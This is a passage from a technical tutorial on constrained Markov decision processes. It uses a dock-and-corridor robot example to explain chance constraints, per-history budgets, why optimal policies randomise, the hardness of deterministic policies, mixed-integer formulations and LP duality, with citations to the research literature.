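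After the first fast drive, further ones do not count against the budget, so the robot should drive fast for the rest of the mission. A mission with at least one fast drive then contains 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of them on average. If a third of missions contain a fast drive, the expected number of fast drives is 4/9, and the reward is 2/3 + 2 × 4/9 = 14/9, compared with 4/3 under the original budget. The optimal policy is to drive fast with probability 3/5 while the flag is clean and always once it is used. This policy is stationary in the four new states but requires one bit of memory in the original two.

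If the event is a failure that ends the run, even the flag is unnecessary. Let r(s) be the probability of failing in state s. We multiply the transition probabilities out of s by 1 − r(s). The overall probability of failure is then the sum of r(s) x(s, a) over all states and actions.

In control engineering, a joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any time during a run. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) treats three versions over a finite horizon: staying in a safe set, reaching a target, and reaching a target without first leaving the safe set. Staying safe requires a flag with two values. The last version requires a flag with three, for runs that have succeeded, have failed or are still undecided. An earlier method solved a sequence of dynamic programs and reached the optimum only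 in the limit. Schmid and colleagues obtain the optimum from two linear programs when states and actions are finite. Their optimal policy chooses at random between two deterministic policies at the start and follows the chosen one throughout.

Rules about the order of events need a longer record. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, for example "after a fast drive, the next drive must be slow". The rule is translated into an automaton, a small state machine that runs alongside the process. Here it has three states, for "clear", "last drive was fast" and "rule broken". The product of the MDP and the automaton has one state for each pair of an MDP state and an automaton state, which makes six for the robot. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching a pair that contains "rule broken". If that probability must be 0 and there is no other budget, the best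 policy alternates between fast and slow drives, starting with a fast one. It earns 26/15, or about 1.73, compared with 2 without the rule.

Some rules, such as "keep returning to the dock for ever", concern runs that never end, and whether a run satisfies them cannot be decided at any single moment. The planner first finds sets of product states in which the process can remain for ever while satisfying the rule. The probability of satisfying the rule is the probability of reaching such a set, so a linear program can again compute it. The main obstacle is the size of the automaton. The usual construction requires a deterministic automaton, whose number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

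### Limits on the probability of overspending

Suppose the total cost of a run may exceed a threshold B with probability at most Δ. Whether a run exceeds B depends on the whole sum, so the state must include the cost so far. If all costs are nonnegative whole numbers, the program needs B + 2 copies of every state, one for each total from 0 to B and one for all totals above B. A second budget of this kind multiplies the number of copies again. With arbitrary costs, there may be too many totals to list. For example, if step t costs either 2^t or nothing, H steps can produce 2^H different totals. In such cases, planners round the costs to a grid.

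Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, add the accumulated cost to the state for a different reason, because they object that ordinary chance constraints reward a controller for failing at low cost. In their one-step example, the controller can either fail for certain at no cost or incur a cost of 1 for a 50% chance of staying safe. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the unique optimum is to choose each option with probability 50%. The same loophole lets a robot drive fast for the rest of the mission once it has failed.

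The remedy is to count the cost of safe runs only. In the example, trying every time, with a 50% chance of safety, is then equally good. The state must now record both whether the run has stayed safe and what it has cost so far. With M_x cells for the safe positions, one state for failure and M_c cost levels, the model has (M_x + 1)M_c states, or just over a million for a grid of 10,000 positions and 100 cost levels. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60%, successful runs cost 19.7 on average, compared with 21.8 under the standard formulation.

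Markov's inequality can avoid the extra states. For a nonnegative total cost C, the probability that C reaches B is at most E[C]/B, so an ordinary budget that keeps E[C] at or below ΔB guarantees the chance limit. The robot's original budget enforces the rule that at most a third of missions may contain a fast drive in this way. Its optimal policy drives fast in only 2/7 of missions and earns 4/3, although the rule allows 14/9. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, warns that the loss from this kind of approximation can be arbitrarily large.

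### Variance and stochastic dominance

A limit on the variance of a total is harder, because x does not determine the variance. If we treat the discount factor as a weight, the robot that waits once and its stationary counterpart have the same x, but only the counterpart's risk varies from run to run.

Adding the accumulated cost C to the state makes E[C²] linear in the new variables. But the variance is E[C²] − (E[C])², and the second term is still quadratic in those variables, which also makes the problem non-convex. For example, a robot that always drives slowly has a risk of 0 on every run, and one that waits once has a risk of 1/3 on every run, so both policies have variance 0. If the robot chooses between them by a coin toss, the variance is 1/36.

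Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis showed in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that maximising the expected total reward over a finite horizon under a limit on its variance is NP-hard. They also gave algorithms that are efficient when the numbers in the problem are small integers. Such algorithms are possible because fixing the mean at a value m makes the conditions E[C] = m and E[C²] ≤ v + m² linear in the enlarged model, which leaves only a search over m.

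Another kind of variance is that of the reward at a typical single step in the long run. It equals Σ r² x − (Σ r x)², so x determines it, but not linearly. In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain (2012) mention earlier work in which penalising variance leads to a nonlinear program over occupancy measures. They propose a risk limit that keeps the program linear.

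Their constraint compares the long-run distribution of a per-step reward z(s, a) with a benchmark distribution Y. The policy's distribution must be at least as good as Y for every decision maker with an increasing, concave utility function, meaning one who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. Equivalently, for every level η, the average of min(z − η, 0), which is minus the shortfall below η, must be at least as large under the policy as under Y. For a fixed η, min(z(s, a) − η, 0) is a known number for each state and action, so the condition is linear in x. There is one condition for each η, but if Y takes finitely many values, checking η at those values is enough.

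We can use as the robot's benchmark the per-step reward from always going and always driving slowly, which is 0 on half the steps and 1 on the other half. The condition at η = 0 always holds because no reward is negative. At η = 1, the shortfall is 1 on every step at the dock and 0 elsewhere, so the robot can spend at most half its steps at the dock, which rules out waiting in the long run. The conditions do not limit how often it drives fast, because extra reward never violates them. They apply to the reward at single steps, so they do not limit how much the total reward varies between runs.

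### Budgets that hold after every history

A CMDP's budget applies only at the start, so an optimal policy can look wrong midway, as Moshe Haviv objected in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. Suppose a truck takes a robot to site A or site B with equal probability, and the robot works there for ever. At both sites a slow step earns 1 at no risk. A fast step has a risk of 1 and earns 3 at site A but 5 at site B. The expected average risk must be at most 1/2. The best plan is to take only slow steps at A and only fast steps at B, which earns 3 per step on average. A robot that arrives at B then runs twice the permitted risk for ever, although a planner who started at B with the same limit would choose fast steps only half the time.

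If the limit applied to each individual run, the robot would drive fast half the time at either site and earn 2.5 on average. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012) reply to Haviv that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way. The robot's remaining budget is 0 if it reaches A and 1 if it reaches B, and it continues optimally given that budget.

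The reply settles the mathematical question, but whether the plan is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. An operator who sends out many robots and cares about total accidents should accept it. People who work at site B could reasonably refuse it, because site A's safety does not help them.

The same feature makes the solution sensitive to the starting distribution. Tercan and Ozay derive their simplest bound from the dual program, whose feasible region does not depend on the starting distribution, so the old dual solution still gives an upper bound when the start changes. For the robot, the dual variable on the risk budget is 2. With fast drives worth 3 − 2 = 1, the state values are 2/3 at the dock and 4/3 in the corridor. Adding 2 × 1/3 for the budget gives 4/3 from the dock, the known optimum, and 2 from the corridor, which is also exact. However, the bound does not supply a policy,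 and the old policy exceeds the budget when the robot starts in the corridor. This was the tightest of the three bounds in Tercan and Ozay's experiments.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) build the stronger requirement into the model. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most θ(s), where s is the current state. If the robot has a threshold of 1/3 both at the dock and in the corridor, its risk from the dock can be at most 1/6, because it needs at least one step to reach the corridor. Its maximum reward is then 1, a quarter less than the original 4/3, which it achieves by always going, and driving fast with probability 1/4.

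A stationary policy is good enough for this robot, but not in general. In Gan and Mandal's three-state example, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃, and ends after one action there. Action a has reward 0 and cost 0, and action b has reward 1 and cost 1. The expected cost can be at most 0 from s₁ and at most 1 from s₂ and s₃. A stationary policy chooses between a and b in s₃ with the same probabilities whichever state came first. Any chance of b would make the expected cost from s₁ positive, so the policy must always choose a and earns 0. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which satisfies every threshold and earns an expected γ/2.

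The argument that made stationary policies sufficient for ordinary CMDPs fails here because occupancy measures average over histories, while the new constraints apply to each history separately. The history-dependent policy takes a and b equally often in s₃, so its stationary counterpart chooses each with probability 1/2. The reward and the total cost are both still γ/2. But the stationary policy has the same expected cost from both starts, so its cost from s₁ is γ/2 when it should be 0.

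Restricting the search to stationary policies also makes the problem hard. Gan and Mandal prove that finding an approximately optimal one is NP-hard, even if small constraint violations are allowed. They encode a logical formula made of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. The process draws a clause at random, the policy picks one of its literals, and the process moves to a state for that literal's variable. There the policy chooses, with some probability q, an action with a reward and a cost of 1. The thresholds allow the policy to pick an unnegated variable only if q is close to 0, and picking a negated one earns the full reward only if q is 1. A stationary policy has a single q for each variable, so it must treat the variable as true in every clause or false in every clause. Finding a stationary policy with a high reward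 therefore amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. A policy with memory can choose q according to the clause it came from, so it can earn the full reward even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

Memory thus removes the source of the hardness, but one cannot list an action for every history because the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Gan and Mandal's method, value-set iteration, computes for each state the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy can achieve from there. It starts with sets that are too large and, in each round, keeps a pair only if its cost is within the state's threshold and the pair equals an immediate reward and cost plus discounted pairs from the next states' sets. This test multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown future pairs, but replacing each product with a new variable makes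 it a linear program. The algorithm rounds the sets to a grid to keep them simple.

In the three-state example, the achievable pairs in s₃ form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In s₁ only (0, 0) is within the threshold, while in s₂ the pairs run from (0, 0) to (γ, γ). The agent needs to remember only its current target pair to carry out the best policy. It arrives in s₃ with the target (0, 0) if it came from s₁ and (1, 1) if it came from s₂, and the target determines its action there.

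For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and δ is the permitted violation of each threshold. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of different costs, so the method suits problems with one or two costs. The example that Gan and Mandal publish with their code has one cost, four states and five actions, and its sets stop changing after 37 rounds.

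## Why do optimal policies under constraints randomise, and what does forbidding it cost?

Because of the risk budget, the robot's best policy is to choose at random between slow and fast in the corridor, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. The number of rows in the linear program limits how much randomising the budget can cause.

### Counting positive variables

If a linear program with nonnegative variables has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. A corner is a feasible point that does not lie halfway between two other feasible points. We turn each budget constraint into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable equal to the unused part of the budget. A corner then has at most as many positive variables, including slacks, as there are equations.

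Suppose a corner had more positive variables than there are equations. With more unknowns than equations, setting the right-hand sides to zero would leave a system with a nonzero solution in those variables. Adding or subtracting a small enough multiple of this solution would keep every original equation satisfied and every variable nonnegative. The original point would lie halfway between the two results, so it could not be a corner.

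A CMDP with S states and K budgets has S + K equations, so at most S + K variables are positive at a corner. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive x(s, a). That leaves at most K other positive variables, so the policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. For example, it may randomise between two actions in K different states, or among K + 1 actions in a single state. The same bound holds if the policy never visits some states. Each unvisited state has no positive x(s, a), and its equation contains none of the positive variables, so both counts fall by one.

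Without budgets, K is 0 and every corner is a deterministic policy. A budget that the policy does not use up has a positive slack variable, which counts as one of the K extra positive variables, so only budgets that are fully used can cause randomising. The robot's program has three equations, for the dock, the corridor and the budget. Its three positive variables are x(dock, go), x(corridor, slow) and x(corridor, fast), one more than the number of states.

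*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for its infinite models. It also shows that some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from a certain step onward. Before that step, randomising adds at most K actions in total. One example is the robot's policy of driving fast with probability 2/3 on the first trip and always slowly afterwards. It needs one random choice, whereas the stationary policy needs one on every trip.

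### One toss at the start or one at every visit

The corners of the feasible region without the budget are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. The robot has three:

| Deterministic policy | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Always go, always slow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Always go, always fast | 2 | 2/3 |

We can therefore rewrite the problem with weights as unknowns. Let policy i have reward R_i and costs C_ik. The problem is to choose nonnegative weights w_i that

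maximise Σ_i w_i R_i

subject to Σ_i w_i C_ik ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K, and Σ_i w_i = 1.

This program has K + 1 rows, so the counting argument gives an optimal solution with at most K + 1 positive weights. The agent can draw one of the corresponding deterministic policies at the start, using the weights as probabilities, and follow it throughout. For the robot, choosing "always slow" or "always fast" with equal probability gives a reward of 4/3 and a risk of 1/3, the same as the best stationary policy. This program is impractical for large problems because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

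Piunovskiy and Zhang prove a version for undiscounted totals with nonnegative costs and possibly continuous states and actions. In their model, some policies may have an infinite expected time to reach the end state, provided those policies are not optimal. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when a given randomised stationary policy can be "split", which means writing its occupancy measure as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of simpler policies.

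Tossing the coin once and tossing it at every visit give the same expected totals here, but they spread the risk differently over missions. Suppose again that the battery fails with probability 1/2 after every step. With a single toss, a mission includes a fast drive with probability 1/4, because the coin must select "always fast" and the battery must last until the robot reaches the corridor. With a toss at every visit, the probability is 2/7. The average number of fast drives per mission is 1/3 in both cases, so a single toss concentrates them in fewer missions.

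The same coin works for both methods only because "always slow" and "always fast" visit the corridor equally often. For other pairs of policies, we have to average the visits, as before, instead of the action probabilities.

### What the robot loses without randomising

Only two kinds of stationary deterministic policy stay within the budget. A robot that always waits earns 0, and one that always goes and drives slowly earns 2/3. The best deterministic policy therefore earns half of the 4/3 that a randomised policy can earn.

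In other problems the loss can be total. If slow drives earned nothing, the best randomised policy would earn 1, but the best stationary deterministic one would earn 0. A second requirement may leave no feasible deterministic policy. For example, no stationary deterministic policy for the original robot earns at least 1 within the risk budget, although many randomised ones do.

A deterministic policy with memory can recover part of the loss. A robot that counts its trips can drive slowly on the first and fast on all later ones. Its risk is 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 1/6, and it earns 2/3 + 2 × 1/6 = 1. No deterministic policy earns more, even with unlimited memory. If the robot is in the corridor at step 1, it must drive slowly, because driving fast would add 1/2 to the risk and exceed the limit. Its later fast drives then add at most 1/6. If it is not in the corridor at step 1, its visits have a total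 weight of at most 1/3 and each is worth at most 3, so it earns at most 1.

If the discount factor γ is above about 0.71, the robot can make up for the whole loss from forbidding randomness by counting its trips. If it never waits, its corridor visits have weights γ, γ³, γ⁵ and so on. Since γ² is at least 1/2 in this range, each weight is no larger than the sum of all later ones. The robot can therefore go through its trips in order and drive fast whenever the remaining budget allows. If always driving fast would exceed the budget, this rule uses the budget up exactly.

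*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the opposite difficulty, in which no randomised policy is optimal. An agent must reach a target with probability 1. Staying where it is costs nothing, and leaving for the target costs 1, discounted by a factor β per step. If the agent leaves with probability δ at each step, its expected cost is δ/(1 − β(1 − δ)), which approaches 0 as δ does. But at δ = 0 the agent never reaches the target, so no policy that meets the constraint has a cost of exactly 0. A stationary deterministic policy must leave immediately, at a cost of 1. An optimum always exists among such policies because there are finitely many.

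### Reasons for wanting determinism

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that deterministic policies are predictable and easy to implement, and that they help several agents coordinate. McMahan's example of a randomised policy is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give reliability, safety and traceability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies. An investigator asking why a robot drove fast on a particular trip can check a fixed rule more easily than a random choice. In medicine, a randomised policy also raises a question of fairness, since it may treat two patients in the same condition differently.

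A CMDP requires very little randomness. With one budget, a single coin toss before the vehicle sets out is enough, and the vehicle behaves deterministically from then on. The operator can record the result for a later audit and share it with other agents that need to coordinate. This answers the complaint about lane changes and most of the complaint about traceability.

It does not help the patients, who still receive different treatments at random. A robot whose coin flip selects "always fast" will also run twice the permitted risk, like the robot at site B, although that is an objection to limiting an average.

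Sometimes the environment supplies the randomness. If the state includes a finely measured temperature, a deterministic rule can use its last digits in place of a coin flip. In discounted models where no single state ever has positive probability, deterministic stationary policies can match the expected reward and costs of any policy, if the rewards and costs per step are bounded.

Continuous actions can help too. Montenegro and colleagues train a policy that adds random noise to a deterministic controller, or to the controller's parameters, and switch the noise off before deployment. They prove that the method converges to the best deterministic policy, under assumptions that rule out poor local optima. A robot with a throttle might settle on a medium speed this way. Our robot has only two speeds, so if we removed the randomness from its optimal policy, we would still have to choose between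 slow and fast.

### Why the deterministic problem is hard

Eugene Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted CMDP is NP-hard. He showed that a special case of this problem is deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node exactly once, which is NP-complete.

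The connection comes from counting visits to the starting node. Let the N nodes be states and let the actions in each state be the outgoing links. A deterministic stationary policy picks one link per node. If it returns to the start after k steps, it does so every k steps, and the discounted number of visits to the start is

1 + β^k + β^{2k} + … = 1/(1 − β^k).

If a deterministic policy never returns to the start, its discounted number of visits there is 1. A loop that does not repeat a node has at most N steps, so a policy that returns has at least 1/(1 − β^N) discounted visits, and exactly that many only if it visits every node before returning. If we minimise the discounted visits to the start subject to a lower bound of 1/(1 − β^N), a deterministic policy reaches the bound if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

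Randomising breaks this connection. In a network with four nodes and β = 1/2, a full tour gives 16/15 visits and a three-node loop gives 8/7. An agent that follows the three-node loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise never returns also averages 16/15 visits, without ever completing a full tour. The linear program finds such mixtures in polynomial time. The same paper also shows that combining several discount factors in one problem makes finding the best stationary policy NP-hard, even when the policy may randomise.

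Savas and colleagues use a similar idea for an agent that must reach a target. Their agent incurs a cost only on arrival, and discounting makes that cost smaller the later it arrives. A deterministic stationary agent that returns to a node repeats the same loop and never arrives. The latest possible arrival therefore follows a path that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether such a path exists is also NP-complete.

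Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard when the policy can depend on time or history. Suppose an agent sees items one after another, each with a value and a weight, and takes or leaves each one. A deterministic policy then amounts to choosing a set of items, and maximising their total value within a weight limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The knapsack problem does have good approximation algorithms, and approximation algorithms for CMDPs build on them.

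### A mixed-integer program for deterministic policies

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduced the search for these policies to mixed-integer programming, with resource-limited agents in mind. The program keeps the flow constraints and budgets and adds a binary variable Δ(s, a) for each state and action:

x(s, a) ≤ M Δ(s, a) for every state s and action a,

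Σ_a Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s,

Δ(s, a) = 0 or 1.

If Δ(s, a) is 0, the policy cannot use action a in state s. If Δ(s, a) is 1, the constraint should have no effect, so the constant M must be at least as large as any value x(s, a) can take. With discounting, the values of x(s, a) add up to 1/(1 − γ), so setting M to this total is always enough. For the robot, the total is 2. If M were 1, the program would have no solution, because x(dock, wait) is 2 when the robot always waits and x(dock, go) is 4/3 when it always goes, both more than 1.

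The binary variables also make it possible to combine several discount factors, which was Dolgov and Durfee's main aim. Each discount factor has its own table of visits and flow constraints, but all the tables must come from the same policy. For randomised policies, this requires equations between ratios of unknowns. For deterministic policies, the tables only need to share the same binary variables, and every constraint stays linear.

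A solver typically handles such a program by branch and bound. It first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program, called the relaxation, whose optimal value is an upper bound on that of the original program. It then picks a binary variable with a fractional value and creates two cases, fixing the variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It can discard any case whose upper bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far.

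For the robot, the relaxation gives 4/3. Setting Δ(corridor, fast) to 0 gives the policy "always go, always slow", which earns 2/3. Setting it to 1 rules out slow drives and gives an upper bound of 1, which the robot would reach by sometimes waiting at the dock. Since this bound exceeds 2/3, the solver has to split the case again. If the robot must always go, its risk is 2/3 and the case is infeasible. If it must always wait, it earns 0. The optimum is therefore 2/3.

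The first upper bound was useless here because M = 2 is too loose. In the optimal randomised solution, each speed has x = 1/3, so both constraints hold with Δ = 1/6. The two binary variables in the corridor add up to only 1/3, so the limit of 1 on their sum has no effect.

A separate M for each variable works better. The budget limits x(corridor, fast) to 1/3, and the flow constraints limit x(corridor, slow) to 2/3. With these values as the constants, the randomised solution would need Δ = 1 for fast and Δ = 1/2 for slow, which together exceed the limit. The relaxation's upper bound therefore falls from 4/3 to 1. In a large problem, lower upper bounds let the solver discard many more cases early. Maximising each x(s, a) separately over the constraints of the original linear program gives such constants, but requires solving one extra linear program per variable.

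A very large M can also produce wrong answers. Solvers typically accept a binary variable that is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. If M is 100,000, a variable equal to 0.00001 counts as 0 but still permits x(s, a) = 1, so the supposedly deterministic policy may randomise.

Without discounting, a valid M is hard to find. In Savas and colleagues' program, it has to exceed the largest expected number of steps that any feasible deterministic policy takes before reaching the target, and computing that number is NP-hard. If every move is deterministic, the number of states suffices, because the agent cannot visit a state twice and still reach the target. For random moves, Savas and colleagues use a large multiple of the number of states. In their delivery example on a grid, the program had 309 binary variables, and the solver ran out of memory after 1,325 seconds on a desktop computer with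 8 GB.

They therefore propose an approximation that computes the fewest steps needed to reach each state and discounts every cost there as if the agent had arrived that early. The modified costs no longer depend on time, and two linear programs find a deterministic policy that minimises their undiscounted total. If all moves are deterministic, the policy's true cost exceeds the optimum by at most the number of states times the largest modified cost. This bound can be weak, and they do not know whether it is tight.

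### Approximation with guarantees

McMahan's 2024 algorithm handles one budget over a finite horizon of H steps. It either reports correctly that no deterministic policy is feasible or returns one that respects the budget and earns nearly the optimal reward V*. McMahan gives two versions:

| Guaranteed reward | Condition | Running time, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least V* − ε | Size of rewards polynomially bounded | H⁷ S⁵ A r_max³ / ε³ |
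| At least (1 − ε) V* | Nonnegative rewards | H⁷ S⁵ A log³(r_max / (r_min p_min)) / ε³ |

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and p_min is the smallest transition probability. The method also covers budgets that every run must stay within, either at the end or after every step, and it extends to discounted problems with an infinite horizon.

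The algorithm reverses the problem, minimising cost while demanding a certain reward. Each state carries a demand v for the expected reward from then on. The agent chooses an action and a new demand v(s′) for every possible next state, such that

r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

Choosing the combination of new demands with the lowest cost is itself a knapsack problem. The algorithm considers the next states one at a time, keeps track of the reward promised so far, and rounds it down to a grid. Rounding down weakens the demands, so the algorithm may lose some reward but never has to exceed the budget.

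McMahan's deterministic policies may depend on the history, so for the robot the algorithm approximates the timetable's reward of 1, not the 2/3 of the best stationary policy. History dependence also matters for complexity. In the Hamiltonian cycle problem with discount factor β = 1 − 1/N, a full tour and the next-longest loop differ by more than 1/(3N) in discounted visits to the start. Approximating the best stationary deterministic policy to that accuracy would decide whether a tour exists, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

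A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow in practice. For 20 states, two actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations before any constant factor. This is a worst-case bound, and McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result mainly settles a question of computational complexity.

With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm has to relax the budgets. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a policy with at least the optimal reward that exceeds each budget by at most ε. The algorithm works for any fixed number of constraints, even of different kinds, as long as the costs are polynomially bounded. If a constraint limits the probability of overspending, the policy may exceed both the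 spending threshold and the permitted probability by up to ε.

As in Chen and Blankenship's dynamic program, the state includes a remaining budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states. For m constraints, the running time grows as H^{6m+1} S^{4m+2} A/ε^{3m}, times a factor that depends on the range of the costs. Adding a second constraint raises the exponent of H from 7 to 13. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. McMahan shows that if the number of constraints can grow as a fixed power of the problem size, even finding a policy that is feasible up to ε is NP-hard.

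### Other restrictions on the policy

A planner may have a few trusted policies and want to use only combinations of them. If the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, the expected reward and costs are linear in the weights, so a small linear program finds the best combination. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that instead draw a policy afresh at every step, with the same weights in every state. It proves that finding the best weights is then NP-hard, even approximately and without cost constraints.

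Their proof uses a network in which each node corresponds to one trusted policy. In effect, the agent draws two nodes in succession and incurs a cost if they are the same or linked. The best strategy is to give equal weight to each node in the largest set that has no links among its nodes. If that set has k nodes, the agent incurs the cost with probability 1/k. Finding good weights is therefore at least as hard as computing k, which is NP-hard. An agent that draws only once, at the start, uses the same node twice and always incurs the cost.

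Optimising over all policies is easier than optimising over weighted combinations of a few trusted ones, because the full problem allows a separate choice of actions in each state, whereas a combination uses the same weights in every state. Banijamali and colleagues found an efficient method that works when the trusted policies visit largely the same states. It combines the policies' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities.

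Other restrictions concern the form of the policy. An operator may want a policy that fits into a small decision tree, or one that takes the same action in all states that look alike to the agent. Integer programs can express such rules, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, argue that putting everything into one program is inefficient, because linear programming is typically much slower at evaluating MDPs than specialised methods. In their tool, SMPMC, a satisfiability solver makes the yes-or-no choices by searching for assignments that satisfy logical formulas. A probabilistic model checker evaluates those choices by computing probabilities and expected rewards.

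In their example, a beetle has to reach a target on a grid of coloured tiles and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose the solver has assigned north to yellow, south to red and west to blue, but has not yet assigned a direction to the fourth colour. The model checker allows the beetle to move in any direction on each tile of that colour. If the beetle still cannot reach the target, no direction for the fourth colour can work. The model checker also finds that the beetle never reaches a red tile, so the solver can rule out every policy that combines north on yellow with west on blue, whatever the direction on red. As in branch and bound, solving an easier problem gives a bound that eliminates many policies at once.

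Heck and colleagues ran SMPMC on 372 benchmarks, allowing 30 minutes for each. Some of these benchmarks require one policy that works in several possible environments. SMPMC solved 262 of the 372, including 75 that no other tool in the comparison solved.

| Task | Benchmarks | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree for all environments | 112 | 77 | 24 |
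| Small decision tree or limited implementation cost | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Policy for all environments | 82 | 43 | 43 |
| Policy without these extra requirements | 106 | 88 | 86 |

The clear advantage is in the first row, where the tool was compared only with a baseline that Heck and colleagues wrote because no existing tool could handle the task. For example, the tool found a five-node decision tree, the smallest possible, for collecting four rocks from unknown positions on a six-by-six grid. The agent slips to the left 10% of the time, and the tree uses these slips to move the agent in a spiral through every cell.

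In the third row, SMPMC and its competitor PAYNT each solved 16 problems that the other did not, so it makes sense to try both. The experiments did not include a mixed-integer program, so they do not directly test the criticism of that approach.

The basic task also differs from a CMDP because it sets a minimum for one expected value and has no separate budget. One can still express the robot's budget by adding a second environment with the same transitions, in which the robot collects 1 minus its risk at every step. Its discounted total in that environment is 2 minus its discounted total risk, so the budget becomes a minimum of 5/3.

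## How are the linear programs solved, and how large can they be?

A CMDP whose policy may randomise can be written as a linear program, so in principle any general LP solver can handle it. The difficulty is the program's size, because it has a variable for every state-action pair, and just 20 yes-or-no features give 2²⁰ states, about a million. Most methods for large CMDPs use the fact that, apart from a few budget constraints, the program is the same as for an ordinary MDP.

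### The dual program and the price of a budget

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solutions bound the first one's optimum. To derive it for a CMDP, choose a number v(s) for each state and a nonnegative number λ_k for each budget such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ_k λ_k c_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Take any feasible table of visits x, multiply each inequality by x(s, a) and add them all up. By the flow constraints, the terms with v add up to Σ_s μ(s) v(s). This gives

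Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ Σ_s μ(s) v(s) + Σ_k λ_k Σ_{s,a} c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ Σ_s μ(s) v(s) + Σ_k λ_k d_k.

The last expression is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The dual program minimises this bound over v and λ. If the CMDP has a feasible policy, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the lowest bound equals the highest reward.

For fixed λ, the inequalities are those of an ordinary MDP in which each unit of cost k reduces the reward by λ_k, so v(s) is the value of state s with these reductions included.

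For the robot, the dual program minimises the bound v(dock) + λ/3. The bound is 2 − λ/3 when λ is below 2, where always driving fast is best, and 2/3 + λ/3 when λ is above 2, where always driving slowly is best. It is lowest at λ = 2, the same value as before. There, v(dock) = 2/3, v(corridor) = 4/3 and the bound equals the best reward, 4/3.

The dual variable of the budget constraint is also the rate at which extra budget raises the reward. With a risk budget d between 0 and 2/3, the robot can earn 2/3 + 2d, so the dual variable is 2. Above 2/3 it is 0, because the robot already drives fast all the time and more budget doesn't raise the reward. Tercan and Ozay point out that their dual bound for a changed start also covers a changed budget. For the robot with a budget of 1, the bound is 2/3 + 2 = 8/3, but the true optimum is 2. Because the best reward is a concave function of the budgets,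 extrapolating from the current dual variable never underestimates the gain from a larger budget but can greatly overestimate it.

### Why the right price is not enough

For an optimal x and an optimal pair (v, λ), both inequalities in the derivation are equalities. The policy therefore uses only actions that are optimal at the given prices, and it uses up every budget that has a positive price. At a price of 2, waiting at the dock is worth 1/3, less than v(dock), so the robot never waits. Driving slowly and driving fast are equally good in the corridor, so an MDP solver may return a deterministic policy that uses either one, but neither policy is optimal under the budget.

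The risk limit provides the missing equation. If the robot always goes and drives fast with probability q, its risk is 2q/3, and setting this equal to the limit of 1/3 gives q = 1/2. If the Lagrange multiplier is even slightly wrong, the policies are no longer tied, and the solver returns a deterministic policy without indicating that it should be mixed with another.

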